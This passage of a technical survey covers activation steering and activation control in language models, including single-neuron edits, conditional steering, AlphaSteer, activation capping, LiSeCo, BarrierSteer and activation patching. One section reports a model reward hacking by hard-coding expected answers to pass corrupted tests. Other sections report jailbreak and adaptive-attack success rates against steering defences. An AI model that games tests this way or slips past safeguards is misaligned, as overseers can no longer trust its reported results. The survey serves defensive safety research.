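GPT-2 small handled two tasks, sentiment and indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions from the humanities and STEM parts of MMLU, and Qwen3-1.7B refused instructions or complied with them. Prompts came in pairs. For a multiple-choice question, the second prompt swaps the correct option with a wrong one. The intervention should move the readout on one prompt to the value the unedited model gives on the other.

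The results depended mainly on how the directions were computed. A pair direction is the difference between the activations on the tested prompt and on its partner. Adding it at strength 1 is the same as activation patching, so using it requires first running the model on the partner, whose output is the target. A fixed direction is the average difference over a set of training pairs and stays the same for every new prompt, like a steering vector in ordinary use.

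In the feedback test, Zhang requested several values for the average logit gap, and a controller adjusted one overall strength to reach each of them. Coverage-Driver's interventions came within tolerance of this many targets:

| Task | Before steering | Pair directions | Fixed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 6 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| STEM | 3 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Refusal | 10 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

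Steering with fixed directions reached two more humanities targets and four more STEM targets than no steering. The choice of algorithm mattered much less. With pair directions, a baseline called Top-k reached 45 and 47.

Zhang measured reachability as the target error at a single strength. On held-out multiple-choice questions, Coverage-Driver met the threshold of 0.4 in all eight runs with pair directions and in none with fixed ones. The same pattern held on the sentiment task, but on the refusal task it never met the threshold. The choice of sites also matters. On the STEM questions used for fitting, Coverage-Driver left an error of 0.06, while randomly chosen sites left 1.17, which is worse than no intervention. A slower greedy search that needs extra runs of the model left 0.02, so the linear shortcut loses some accuracy.

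A reversal test applied the opposite edit to the partner prompt, which should restore the original behaviour. Across three selection algorithms, this worked in 44 of 48 multiple-choice runs with pair directions and in none of the 48 with fixed directions.

The dose-response test showed that a smooth response to intervention strength is weak evidence of control. With fixed directions on STEM, raising the strength moved the readout steadily towards the target in half of the runs and steadily away from it in the other half. For refusal, all 48 curves rose with every increase in strength, but the interventions never met the target threshold or passed the reversal test.

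Zhang also tested whether an intervention works on new questions. Keeping the same sites but refitting the strengths, using pair directions for the new questions, recovered about 99% of the requested change in both subject areas. Freezing the entire intervention recovered only about 2%. Frozen sentiment interventions recovered 94% of the average change for Coverage-Driver, but the standard deviation between runs was 54 percentage points.

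Zhang measured off-target change on 32 other MMLU prompts, with an upper limit of 0.001 on the KL divergence. On the multiple-choice tasks, the mean divergence ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, more than a hundred times the limit. For comparison, the toy edit that changed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 had a divergence of 0.23. The 32 prompts come from the same exam as the target questions, so the change on ordinary text may be smaller.

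Refusal came closest to the threshold. With Driver-OMP, four of eight runs met it on average, but only two met it on every prompt. An average over 32 prompts can be much smaller than the divergence on one of them. If one prompt diverged by 0.032 and the others did not change, the mean would be 0.001.

The theory defines an energy limit and a penalty for off-target change, but Zhang left both out of the refit in the multiple-choice and refusal experiments. Coverage-Driver therefore reached 46 and 47 targets using a few well-chosen sites, with no other constraints. No one has tested whether it could reach as many under an off-target threshold of 0.001. Even a certificate would include no margin for new prompts.

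### Editing a single neuron

The narrowest limit on place allows one neuron. A neuron in an MLP has an activation $a_n$, which depends on the text, and an output vector $w_n$, which does not. The MLP adds to the residual stream the sum

$$\sum_n a_n w_n$$

Raising one neuron's activation by $\Delta$ therefore adds $\Delta w_n$ to the residual stream. This is ordinary steering with $w_n$ as the steering vector. Although the edit changes only one number inside the MLP, it can change every number in the residual stream.

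Researchers long considered single neurons poor targets for intervention, because one neuron often fires on unrelated texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron can make the same contribution in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues similarly found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

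Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". In their tests, neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them required no labelled examples. The vector is no longer gated by context when used this way, because the experimenter decides when to add it.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used one neuron to control how readily a model recommends buying shares. They gave the model equally strong positive and negative evidence about each of 427 companies and computed

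$$\pi = \frac{\text{buys} - \text{sells}}{\text{buys} + \text{sells}}$$

A model that always buys scores 1, and one that always sells scores −1. To choose the neuron, Park and colleagues first used gradients to screen for neurons that affect the gap between the "buy" and "sell" logits. For each remaining neuron, they used some of the companies to calculate which shifts should produce a range of target scores. They then applied those shifts to the other companies and kept the neuron with the smallest error. In Qwen3-8B, the chosen neuron had a root-mean-square error of 0.038, but the next best had an error of only 0.048, so the chosen neuron is not uniquely suited.

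Shifting the chosen neuron at every token moved the score steadily in one direction in all five models tested, and in four of them the score could cover nearly the whole range from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues found no systematic loss across seven benchmarks. When the model worked as an agent on investment tasks, however, the shift changed what it searched for and which evidence it selected, as well as its final answer. Balancing the score at zero changed 29.6% of Qwen3-8B's decisions in investment tasks.

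An edit to a single neuron can still be very large. For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons alone, up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" Each push moved the residual stream by 0.5 to 1.25 times its typical length, and the researchers kept the strongest push that still gave a coherent reply. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as "I am a smallpox virus." Another AI model labelled the replies, and no human checked the labels.

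### Steering random tokens

An intervention can also skip tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues toss a biased coin at each token $t$ and steer only if it comes up heads:

$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The steering vector has length 1 and combines features from a sparse autoencoder. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Making the text more fearful or sad required steering more tokens, with 70% of them keeping over 75% of the effect. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens.

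Attention probably explains part of this, since an unsteered token can still attend to the steered ones before it. The main comparison also holds $\alpha$ fixed, so steering half the tokens halves the expected energy. This comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of skipping tokens from the benefit of lower total energy.

The coin limits the number of steered tokens only on average. With $p = 0.5$ and 100 tokens, the expected number is 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The coin also doesn't make any single push smaller. Sparser steering works best at a higher strength, so the activations of steered tokens may move further than under full steering.

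Eshraghi and colleagues also tried a single coin toss for each text, which steers either all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none. At $p = 0.5$, this leaves half of all texts unsteered, which would be undesirable in a safeguard. For fear in Llama-3.1-8B, separate tosses had about twice the effect of the 32-token version. But the 32-token version steers nothing after the opening window, so the same $p$ does not give the same amount of steering.

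### Acting only when a condition holds

A coin toss ignores what the text is about. Conditional steering uses the activation to decide whether to act. Bruce Lee and colleagues developed the idea in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025), which uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ marks a kind of prompt, such as requests for hate speech, and a behaviour vector $v$ produces the response, such as refusal. In simplified form the strength is

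$$g(h) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. Let $c = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\theta = 0.5$. The activation $(3, 4, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $c$ and gets the full push. The activation $(2, 4, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.45 and gets none. Park and colleagues mention a related method, FairSteer, which adds a debiasing vector only when it detects activation patterns linked to social bias. LiSeCo, which also acts only when needed, ties the condition to a region of activation space.

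Unlike a small dose of steering applied to every prompt, conditional steering leaves the model's predictions unchanged whenever the condition fails. How well it protects ordinary prompts therefore depends on how accurately the condition excludes them. If the condition wrongly holds for 2% of ordinary prompts, and steering changes each of those by a KL divergence of 0.5, the average over all ordinary prompts is only 0.01. That small average hides the full effect on the affected prompts. A slight rewording can also carry a prompt across the threshold, switching the edit from off to full strength.

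### Making the edit vanish on ordinary prompts

AlphaSteer, a refusal method from 2025, replaces the switch with a linear formula. It adds $\lambda D h$ to the activation, where $\lambda$ is the overall strength and $D$ is a matrix fitted to satisfy two conditions:

$$Dh \approx 0 \ \text{ on ordinary prompts}, \qquad Dh \approx r \ \text{ on harmful prompts}$$

Here $r$ is a refusal vector. To meet the first condition, AlphaSteer finds directions in which ordinary activations have almost no component, called their null space, and makes $D$ ignore everything else. Within that space it fits $D$ to the second condition by least squares. Since every harmful activation has the same target $r$, the fitted matrix can only produce multiples of $r$, and the edit simplifies to

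$$h' = h + \lambda\,(s \cdot h)\, r$$

for some vector $s$ in the null space.

Suppose ordinary activations always have a zero in the third coordinate, and harmful ones have a 2 there. The vector $s = (0, 0, 0.5)$ then gives $s \cdot h = 0$ for $(3, 4, 0)$ and $s \cdot h = 1$ for $(3, 4, 2)$. An activation in between, $(3, 4, 0.4)$, gives $0.2$ and gets a fifth of the push, because the push scales with $s \cdot h$ instead of switching on at a threshold. Since $s \cdot h$ is linear in $h$, it is also zero for every weighted sum of the ordinary activations used to build $s$, including sums that were not in the sample.

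That guarantee depends on new ordinary prompts staying within the same directions. Activations from thousands of real prompts have at least a small component in almost every direction, so a practical method has to treat the directions with the smallest components as if they were empty. The edit can then change ordinary activations too. If $p$ is the part of an ordinary activation that lies in those directions, the edit moves the activation by at most $\lambda\,\|s\|\,\|p\|\,\|r\|$. This unwanted change is largest when harmful and ordinary prompts are hard to tell apart. If harmful activations had only 0.1 in the third coordinate, $s$ would need a 10 there, and an ordinary activation with 0.05 would get half the push that harmful ones get. A harmful prompt whose activation looks ordinary in these directions gets no push.

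### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A formula of almost the same form turned up in an unexpected place in November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. That model tends to repeat the same lines until it runs out of room. On the benchmark MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, as Barry (2026) notes in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

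Astra built a direction $d$ that represents looping and subtracted multiples of it from neurons' output vectors. According to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, the edit changes 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19, which works out to 64 neurons in each layer, or 0.016% of the model's weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%.

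Takehi and colleagues present this as a new way of programming a network through its weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that it is activation steering. The algebra supports them. Replacing each chosen output vector $w_n$ with $w_n - c_n d$ changes what the layer adds to the residual stream by

$$-\Big(\sum_n c_n a_n\Big)\, d$$

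This is a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the neurons' current activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a general first-order equivalence between weight updates and activation interventions. For Astra's edit, the equivalence is exact at each edited layer because the output vectors enter the sum linearly.

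Astra's method for finding $d$ was also familiar. Astra generated pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used them to isolate the direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that these synthetic texts worked substantially better than Qwen's real outputs, and they improved the edit further by keeping $d$ and training the vector that sets the strength. Barry showed that choosing which weights to change is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The solution took a couple of minutes to compute, compared with about eight hours for Astra's search, and changed an eighth as many weights.

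AlphaSteer's formula is fitted to keep its strength near zero on ordinary prompts. The formula for Astra's edit includes neither such a condition nor a cap. The edit does little on text without loops if the chosen neurons are barely active there, but it pushes the model towards looping if their weighted sum turns negative. There is no sign of widespread harm in the scores. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Barry reports a rise from 21.0% to 62.3%. But the unedited model loops on that test too, so the gain from stopping loops could hide losses elsewhere. A model that seldom loops would be a cleaner test, and on one such model, Gemma 3 270M, Astra found no edit that meaningfully improved its mathematics.

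## Keeping activations inside an allowed region

A region limit determines where an activation ends up. The experimenter defines a set of allowed activations, leaves an activation alone if it is already in the set, and otherwise moves it to the set's edge. Conditional steering determines when to push an activation, but not where the push should stop.

### Clamping one component

The simplest region restricts an activation's component along a single direction. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $p = h \cdot v$ the component of $h$ along it. Clamping keeps $p$ between a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$:

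$$h' = \begin{cases} h - (p-b)\,v & \text{if } p > b\\ h + (a-p)\,v & \text{if } p < a\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Let $v = (0, 0, 1)$, with limits 0 and 1. Only the third coordinate can change. The activation $(3, 4, 2)$ becomes $(3, 4, 1)$, $(3, 4, -1)$ becomes $(3, 4, 0)$, and $(3, 4, 0.5)$ stays the same.

Unlike conditional steering, clamping has no sudden jump at its threshold, because the correction is zero at the limit and grows with the excess. But clamping doesn't limit how far an activation can be moved. For example, capping the third coordinate at 1 would move $(3, 4, 50)$ by 49.

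To set the limits, researchers usually run the model on many texts without intervening, record $p$ each time, and choose percentiles of the recorded values. Eshraghi and colleagues added clamping to every steering method they tested because they expected plain addition to push activations out of the model's usual range and make the text incoherent or repetitive.

### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

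*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used clamping to keep chat models in character. Training teaches these models to play a helpful assistant, but they can slip into other roles. In simulated conversations, three models stayed close to their default character while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

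To find a direction for this drift, Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. Another AI model judged whether each answer fitted its role, and Lu and colleagues discarded those that did not. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is

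$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where the first term is the average activation in the model's default answers and the second is the average of the role vectors. This is the usual recipe for a steering vector, with role-play as the opposite behaviour. At the middle layer of all three models, the axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the direction in which the role vectors vary most.

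Activation capping then applies the edit

$$h' = h - \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)\; v$$

The formula requires $v$ to have length 1, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit by raising the component along the axis to $\tau$ whenever it is below $\tau$.

To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 projections from default and role-played answers and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They note that the average Assistant response lies at about the same percentile. This is surprising if the percentiles count upwards from the role-playing end, because the axis is built to place the average default answer above the average role. Counting from the Assistant end would explain it, but the cap would then edit most role-played answers rather than only the lowest quarter. Either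 way, a limit near the Assistant's average also edits many ordinary answers.

Capping helped only when applied at several layers at once. The best settings capped activations at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

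These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that produced the figures. Many jailbreaks also still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of attempts successful.

Lu and colleagues also replayed a few long conversations with capping on. In one, a user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of machine consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen generated a reply assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, its replies were hedged and gently encouraged healthier behaviour.

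One component can't capture everything that makes an answer safe. The roles "angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the Assistant along the axis, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, a model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers in the next turn.

### Capping against reward hacking

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested an upper limit on activations in Qwen3.5-27B. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. They gave the model programming problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, such as by writing the expected answers into the code. The unedited model cheated on 27% of the problems.

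Their main direction separates sentences in which the model commits to cheating from sentences in which it declines to. They plotted how both kinds of sentence project onto this direction, chose limits that separate the two groups, and, at layer 35, capped the activations' component along the direction while the model reasoned. Cheating fell to 3% or less, and the share of ordinary problems solved did not change significantly from 75%. They also used floors to push the model towards citing written rules against cheating, but these tended to work less well.

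Other methods were more effective than capping. Putting the rules in the prompt reduced cheating to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect in long tasks. Adding an optimised vector at every reasoning token, without a cap, reduced cheating to zero and raised the share of ordinary problems solved to 82%. Capping's advantage in this experiment is that it changes fewer activations.

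The experiment also shows that a natural range depends on the kind of text. When Meek and colleagues moved from code to ordinary questions, the distribution of the projections changed, and the researchers needed 91 new examples to choose new limits.

### LiSeCo: letting a classifier define the region

A percentile tells a user little about what the model will write. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, instead state the limits as scores for a property of the text, such as its probability of being toxic. At each layer they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the activation by learned weights $w$ and converts the result to a probability:

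$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The user chooses a lowest and a highest allowed score, $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$. Since $\sigma$ always increases, the score lies in this range exactly when

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{\min}}{1-\alpha_{\min}} \;\le\; w \cdot h \;\le\; \ln\frac{\alpha_{\max}}{1-\alpha_{\max}}$$

The allowed region is the space between two parallel flat boundaries.

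LiSeCo looks for the shortest vector $\theta$ that brings $h + \theta$ into this region. Suppose $w \cdot h$ exceeds the upper limit, which we can call $c$. Any $\theta$ has a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't affect the score and only makes $\theta$ longer, so the shortest correction has the form $\theta = kw$. It needs to reach only the boundary, where $w \cdot (h + kw) = c$. Solving for $k$ gives

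$$\theta = \frac{c - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\; w$$

The same formula works for the lower limit, and an activation already inside the region gets $\theta = 0$. Suppose the probe uses only the third coordinate, so $w = (0, 0, 1)$. If that coordinate is 2 and the limit $c$ is 1, the correction is $(0, 0, -1)$. LiSeCo therefore clamps activations along the probe's direction, with limits expressed as classifier scores.

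A modest-looking score limit can require a large edit. In their main comparisons, Cheng and Amo Alonso allowed scores of at most 0.005, which corresponds to $c \approx -5.3$. With the same $w$, an activation whose third coordinate is 2 would have to move by 7.3. Even an activation at −3, to which the probe assigns only a 5% probability of being toxic, would have to move by 2.3. The edit may therefore be zero less often than "zero when already inside" suggests.

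Cheng and Amo Alonso find the smallest correction at each layer separately, so the corrections together may not be the smallest total edit. Finding the smallest total edit would require predicting how each correction changes all later layers, which is too slow to do during generation.

In an appendix, they solve the reverse problem and find the edit of a fixed length that gives the lowest possible score. The solution is a push of that length along the probe's direction, which is ordinary steering. Where the activation ends up then depends on where it started, whereas clamping moves it as far as needed to reach a fixed end point.

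### What LiSeCo did to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained probes for toxicity and sentiment on 24,000 texts each, and a probe for English versus Spanish on about 1,600 sentences. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. They then used LiSeCo to edit the activations at all layers from about the eighth onwards while the models continued ten-word prompts.

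After each edit, the probe scores fell within the requested range, for ranges centred anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The formula ensures this, so the result mainly confirms that the code works.

The effect on the text was weaker. For toxicity, each model received 160 to 186 prompts, half of which had led the unedited model to write something toxic. The sentiment test used 500 prompts, chosen the same way for negativity. Lowering the allowed score steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations, but even the strictest limits did not eliminate them, and the share did not match the allowed score. Still, LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as the best competing method, and perplexity stayed close to that of unedited text.

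The same classifiers labelled the probes' training texts and graded these continuations. The results therefore show how well LiSeCo works according to those classifiers, and people might judge the text differently.

Switching English text to Spanish worked best, at least on text like the training data. The table gives the average probability, according to a separate language classifier, that the output was Spanish:

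| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probes were trained only on English and Spanish, so they may well have classified Portuguese activations as Spanish. The edit kept every activation in the allowed region in these runs too.

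LiSeCo's effect also depended on which layers it edited. When it edited only the last layer, the average probability of Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.45. Editing from layer 8 onwards raised it to between 0.92 and 0.99. Editing every layer worked about as well, but Mistral's perplexity rose from 11.8 to 41.8.

### BarrierSteer: a region with curved edges

Flat boundaries can't separate safe from unsafe activations if the two groups curve around each other. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small neural network $b$ to be positive on activations from safe responses and negative on activations from unsafe ones. Their method, BarrierSteer, defines the allowed region as the activations where $b(h) \ge 0$. The training labels apply to whole responses, so every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, including its harmless words.

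A function used this way is called a control barrier function. Engineers use such functions to keep moving systems, such as robots, out of dangerous states. Tran and colleagues treat text generation as movement from the activation at one token, $h_{t-1}$, to the activation at the next, $h_t$. They require each step $u$ to satisfy

$$\nabla b(h_t) \cdot u + \rho\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

The gradient $\nabla b$ points in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest, so the first term estimates how much the step changes $b$. The positive number $\rho$ sets the limits on this change. Outside the region, $b$ must rise by at least a fraction $\rho$ of the shortfall. Inside, $b$ may fall by at most a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining margin.

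The model's own step is $h_t - h_{t-1}$. If $h_t$ is outside the region and this step breaks the condition, BarrierSteer replaces it with the closest step that satisfies the condition. With a single barrier, the correction points along the barrier's gradient, for the same reason that LiSeCo's correction points along $w$.

BarrierSteer's guarantee is weaker than LiSeCo's because it can leave the activation outside the allowed region. Suppose the third coordinate may be at most 1, so $b(h) = 1 - h_3$, and let $\rho = 0.01$, the value used in the main experiments. If the coordinate is 1.5 at the previous token and 2 at the current one, the condition requires the current value to be at least 0.01 below the previous one. BarrierSteer therefore sets it to 1.49, while LiSeCo would set it to 1. If the previous value had been 3, the current value of 2 would already satisfy the condition, and BarrierSteer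 would leave it unchanged.

Tran and colleagues prove that activations inside the region stay there and that those outside approach it exponentially, provided that the movement from token to token is smooth and small enough for a linear approximation. They consider this assumption reasonable because the method checks the barrier again at every token. But consecutive tokens can be very different words with very different activations, so the theorem may often not apply.

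Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer at layer 20 of four models, using harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a mathematics test, without and with BarrierSteer:

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
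| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The training data used the same nine known attacks with different requests. It did not include the adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The adaptive attack succeeded about half the time on Gemma, where the known attacks never did. That rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

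Scores on MMLU fell by less than two points, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four. Qwen2's GSM8K score fell by almost half, although Tran and colleagues conclude that BarrierSteer maintains performance. Three other activation-editing methods lowered it to about the same level, and reducing $\rho$ tenfold did not help. The cause may therefore be something these runs had in common rather than the barrier.

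Raising $\rho$ to 1 sharply reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2, to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, up from 29%, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them into a smooth function that is positive only if all 14 barriers are positive. On Qwen2-1.5B, a single barrier reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and the combination reduced them to 0.9%. When linear probes replaced the neural networks, the combination reduced them to 2.9%. The neural networks' curved boundaries therefore helped, but linear probes achieved most of the reduction.

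### ODESteer: many small steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, also use a barrier, but they move the activation in many small steps at a single token. Their barrier compares how common an activation is among desirable and undesirable examples:

$$b(h) = \ln \frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)}$$

If both groups have the same round, bell-shaped distribution around their averages, the barrier's gradient is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ everywhere. This is the usual steering vector, so adding it is one large step along this gradient. ODESteer allows more complicated distributions and recomputes the direction after each small step. It beat one-step methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, by 2.5% on UltraFeedback, a test of helpfulness, and by 2.4% on a toxicity test.

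Zhao and colleagues cite a result from control theory that if $b$ always rises, the activation will eventually enter the region $b \ge 0$ and stay there. An activation inside the region does stay there, but the condition as they state it does not guarantee that one outside will enter. $b$ could rise from −1 towards −0.5 in ever smaller steps and never reach zero. ODESteer also stops after a fixed amount of movement, so the activation may still be outside the region.

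### From a guarantee on activations to one on text

LiSeCo guarantees that, immediately after an edit, the activation at that layer and token has a probe score in the allowed range. This holds for any prompt, including an adversarial one, apart from rounding errors. The guarantee does not cover what later layers do with the activation.

For example, suppose clamping changes $(3, 4, 2)$ to $(3, 4, 1)$, and the next layer adds a third of the first coordinate to the third. The result is $(3, 4, 2)$ again. A second clamp after that layer would correct it, which may be one reason editing several layers works better than editing one. But any layers after the last clamp can still undo its effect.

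Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition in an appendix under which the guarantee would extend to the text. Let $A$ be the classifier that scores the finished text, and let $G$ stand for everything the model does after the edited layer. The condition is

$$f(h) = A(G(h)) \quad \text{for every possible activation } h$$

If the probe's score always equals the text's score, then keeping one in range keeps the other in range. The proof is therefore short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting the condition. It requires at least the following:

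1. **The probe is correct everywhere.** It must give the right score even for activations that the model never produces by itself, since an edit can create them. The training data contains only natural activations.
2. **Training leaves no error.** The toxicity probes were wrong about one time in ten, and the sentiment probes nearly one time in five.
3. **Only the probe's direction matters.** The probe's score depends only on $w \cdot h$, so the text's score would have to as well. Changes in all other directions, of which there are thousands, could have no effect on toxicity.
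4. **The activation determines the text.** In practice, later layers also read other tokens' activations, and the model draws its next token at random. The same activation can therefore lead to different texts.

Cheng and Amo Alonso state the first two requirements and acknowledge that they rarely hold in practice. The other two follow from the equation. Even if all four held, the guarantee would apply to the classifier's score, so that score would also have to match human judgments of toxicity.

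A weaker condition could still be useful. If the probe's score and the text's score never differed by more than 0.05 on edited activations, limiting the probe's score to 0.10 would keep the text's score below 0.15. Measuring the difference on a sample of prompts would not establish such a bound, because an attacker can look for prompts outside the sample. Cheng and Amo Alonso do not prove such a bound, and neither do Tran and colleagues, who say that their guarantees cover activations and not the generated text.

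### Is this control or only steering?

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering, which pushes a model towards a desired result without guaranteeing success, from control, which enforces stated limits on the model's activations or outputs with a formal guarantee. They classify LiSeCo as control and earlier methods, such as activation addition, as steering.

Adding a fixed vector to an activation can leave it outside the allowed region or push it much too far, whereas LiSeCo always puts it inside the region.

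But some earlier methods also control activations by this definition, although their inventors did not describe them that way. Ablating a direction guarantees that the activation's component along it is exactly zero, and rotating to a chosen cosine guarantees the final angle. LiSeCo gives the same edit as ablation if both limits are set to a score of 0.5, since $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$.

The definition also covers "activations or outputs", so it is easy to mistake control of one for control of the other. LiSeCo controls the probe's score, which makes toxic text less likely but doesn't keep its toxicity within a stated limit. It is therefore still a steering method with respect to the text.

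## Tracing an intervention's influence through the network

LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the edited layer, and the edit's effect on the text depends on the computation after that layer. Most methods for tracing this effect come from interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs. They were designed to find the components responsible for a behaviour, but they also help explain how an edit affects the output through later layers.

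### Three runs and a recovery score

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) score a patch by comparing three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run.

Let $g$ be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The recovery score is

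$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $g$ is 2.2 in the clean run, −1.8 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run. The score is then $3.0/4.0 = 0.75$, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means the patch left $g$ unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored $g$ to its clean value. If the patch moved $g$ to −2.6, the score would be −0.2, and the clean activation would be pushing the output towards "Rome".

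Repeating the patched run for each component produces a map of scores. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and token, then moving to smaller components such as single attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) or neurons. The scores don't have to add up to 1. For example, the last token's final vector always scores 1, because the next-token logits depend only on that vector. A high score at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model looked up the answer there.

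Patching can also reveal what a component represents. The six-neuron network from CS 221M returns the larger of two numbers. Two of its neurons compute $x - y$ and $y - x$, and output zero if the result is negative. If the experimenter gives the network 3 and 5 but copies in both neurons' values from a run on 8 and 2, it returns 3. The two neurons represent which number is larger. In the run on 8 and 2 that was the first number, so the patched network returns the first number of its own input.

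### Restoring and destroying an activation

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour. The reverse procedure puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was *necessary* to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

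Suppose a component C works only if both A and B are clean. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Suppose instead that C works if either A or B is clean. Restoring either one is then enough, but corrupting only one has no effect, because the other takes its place. An experimenter who only restores components, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss both A and B.

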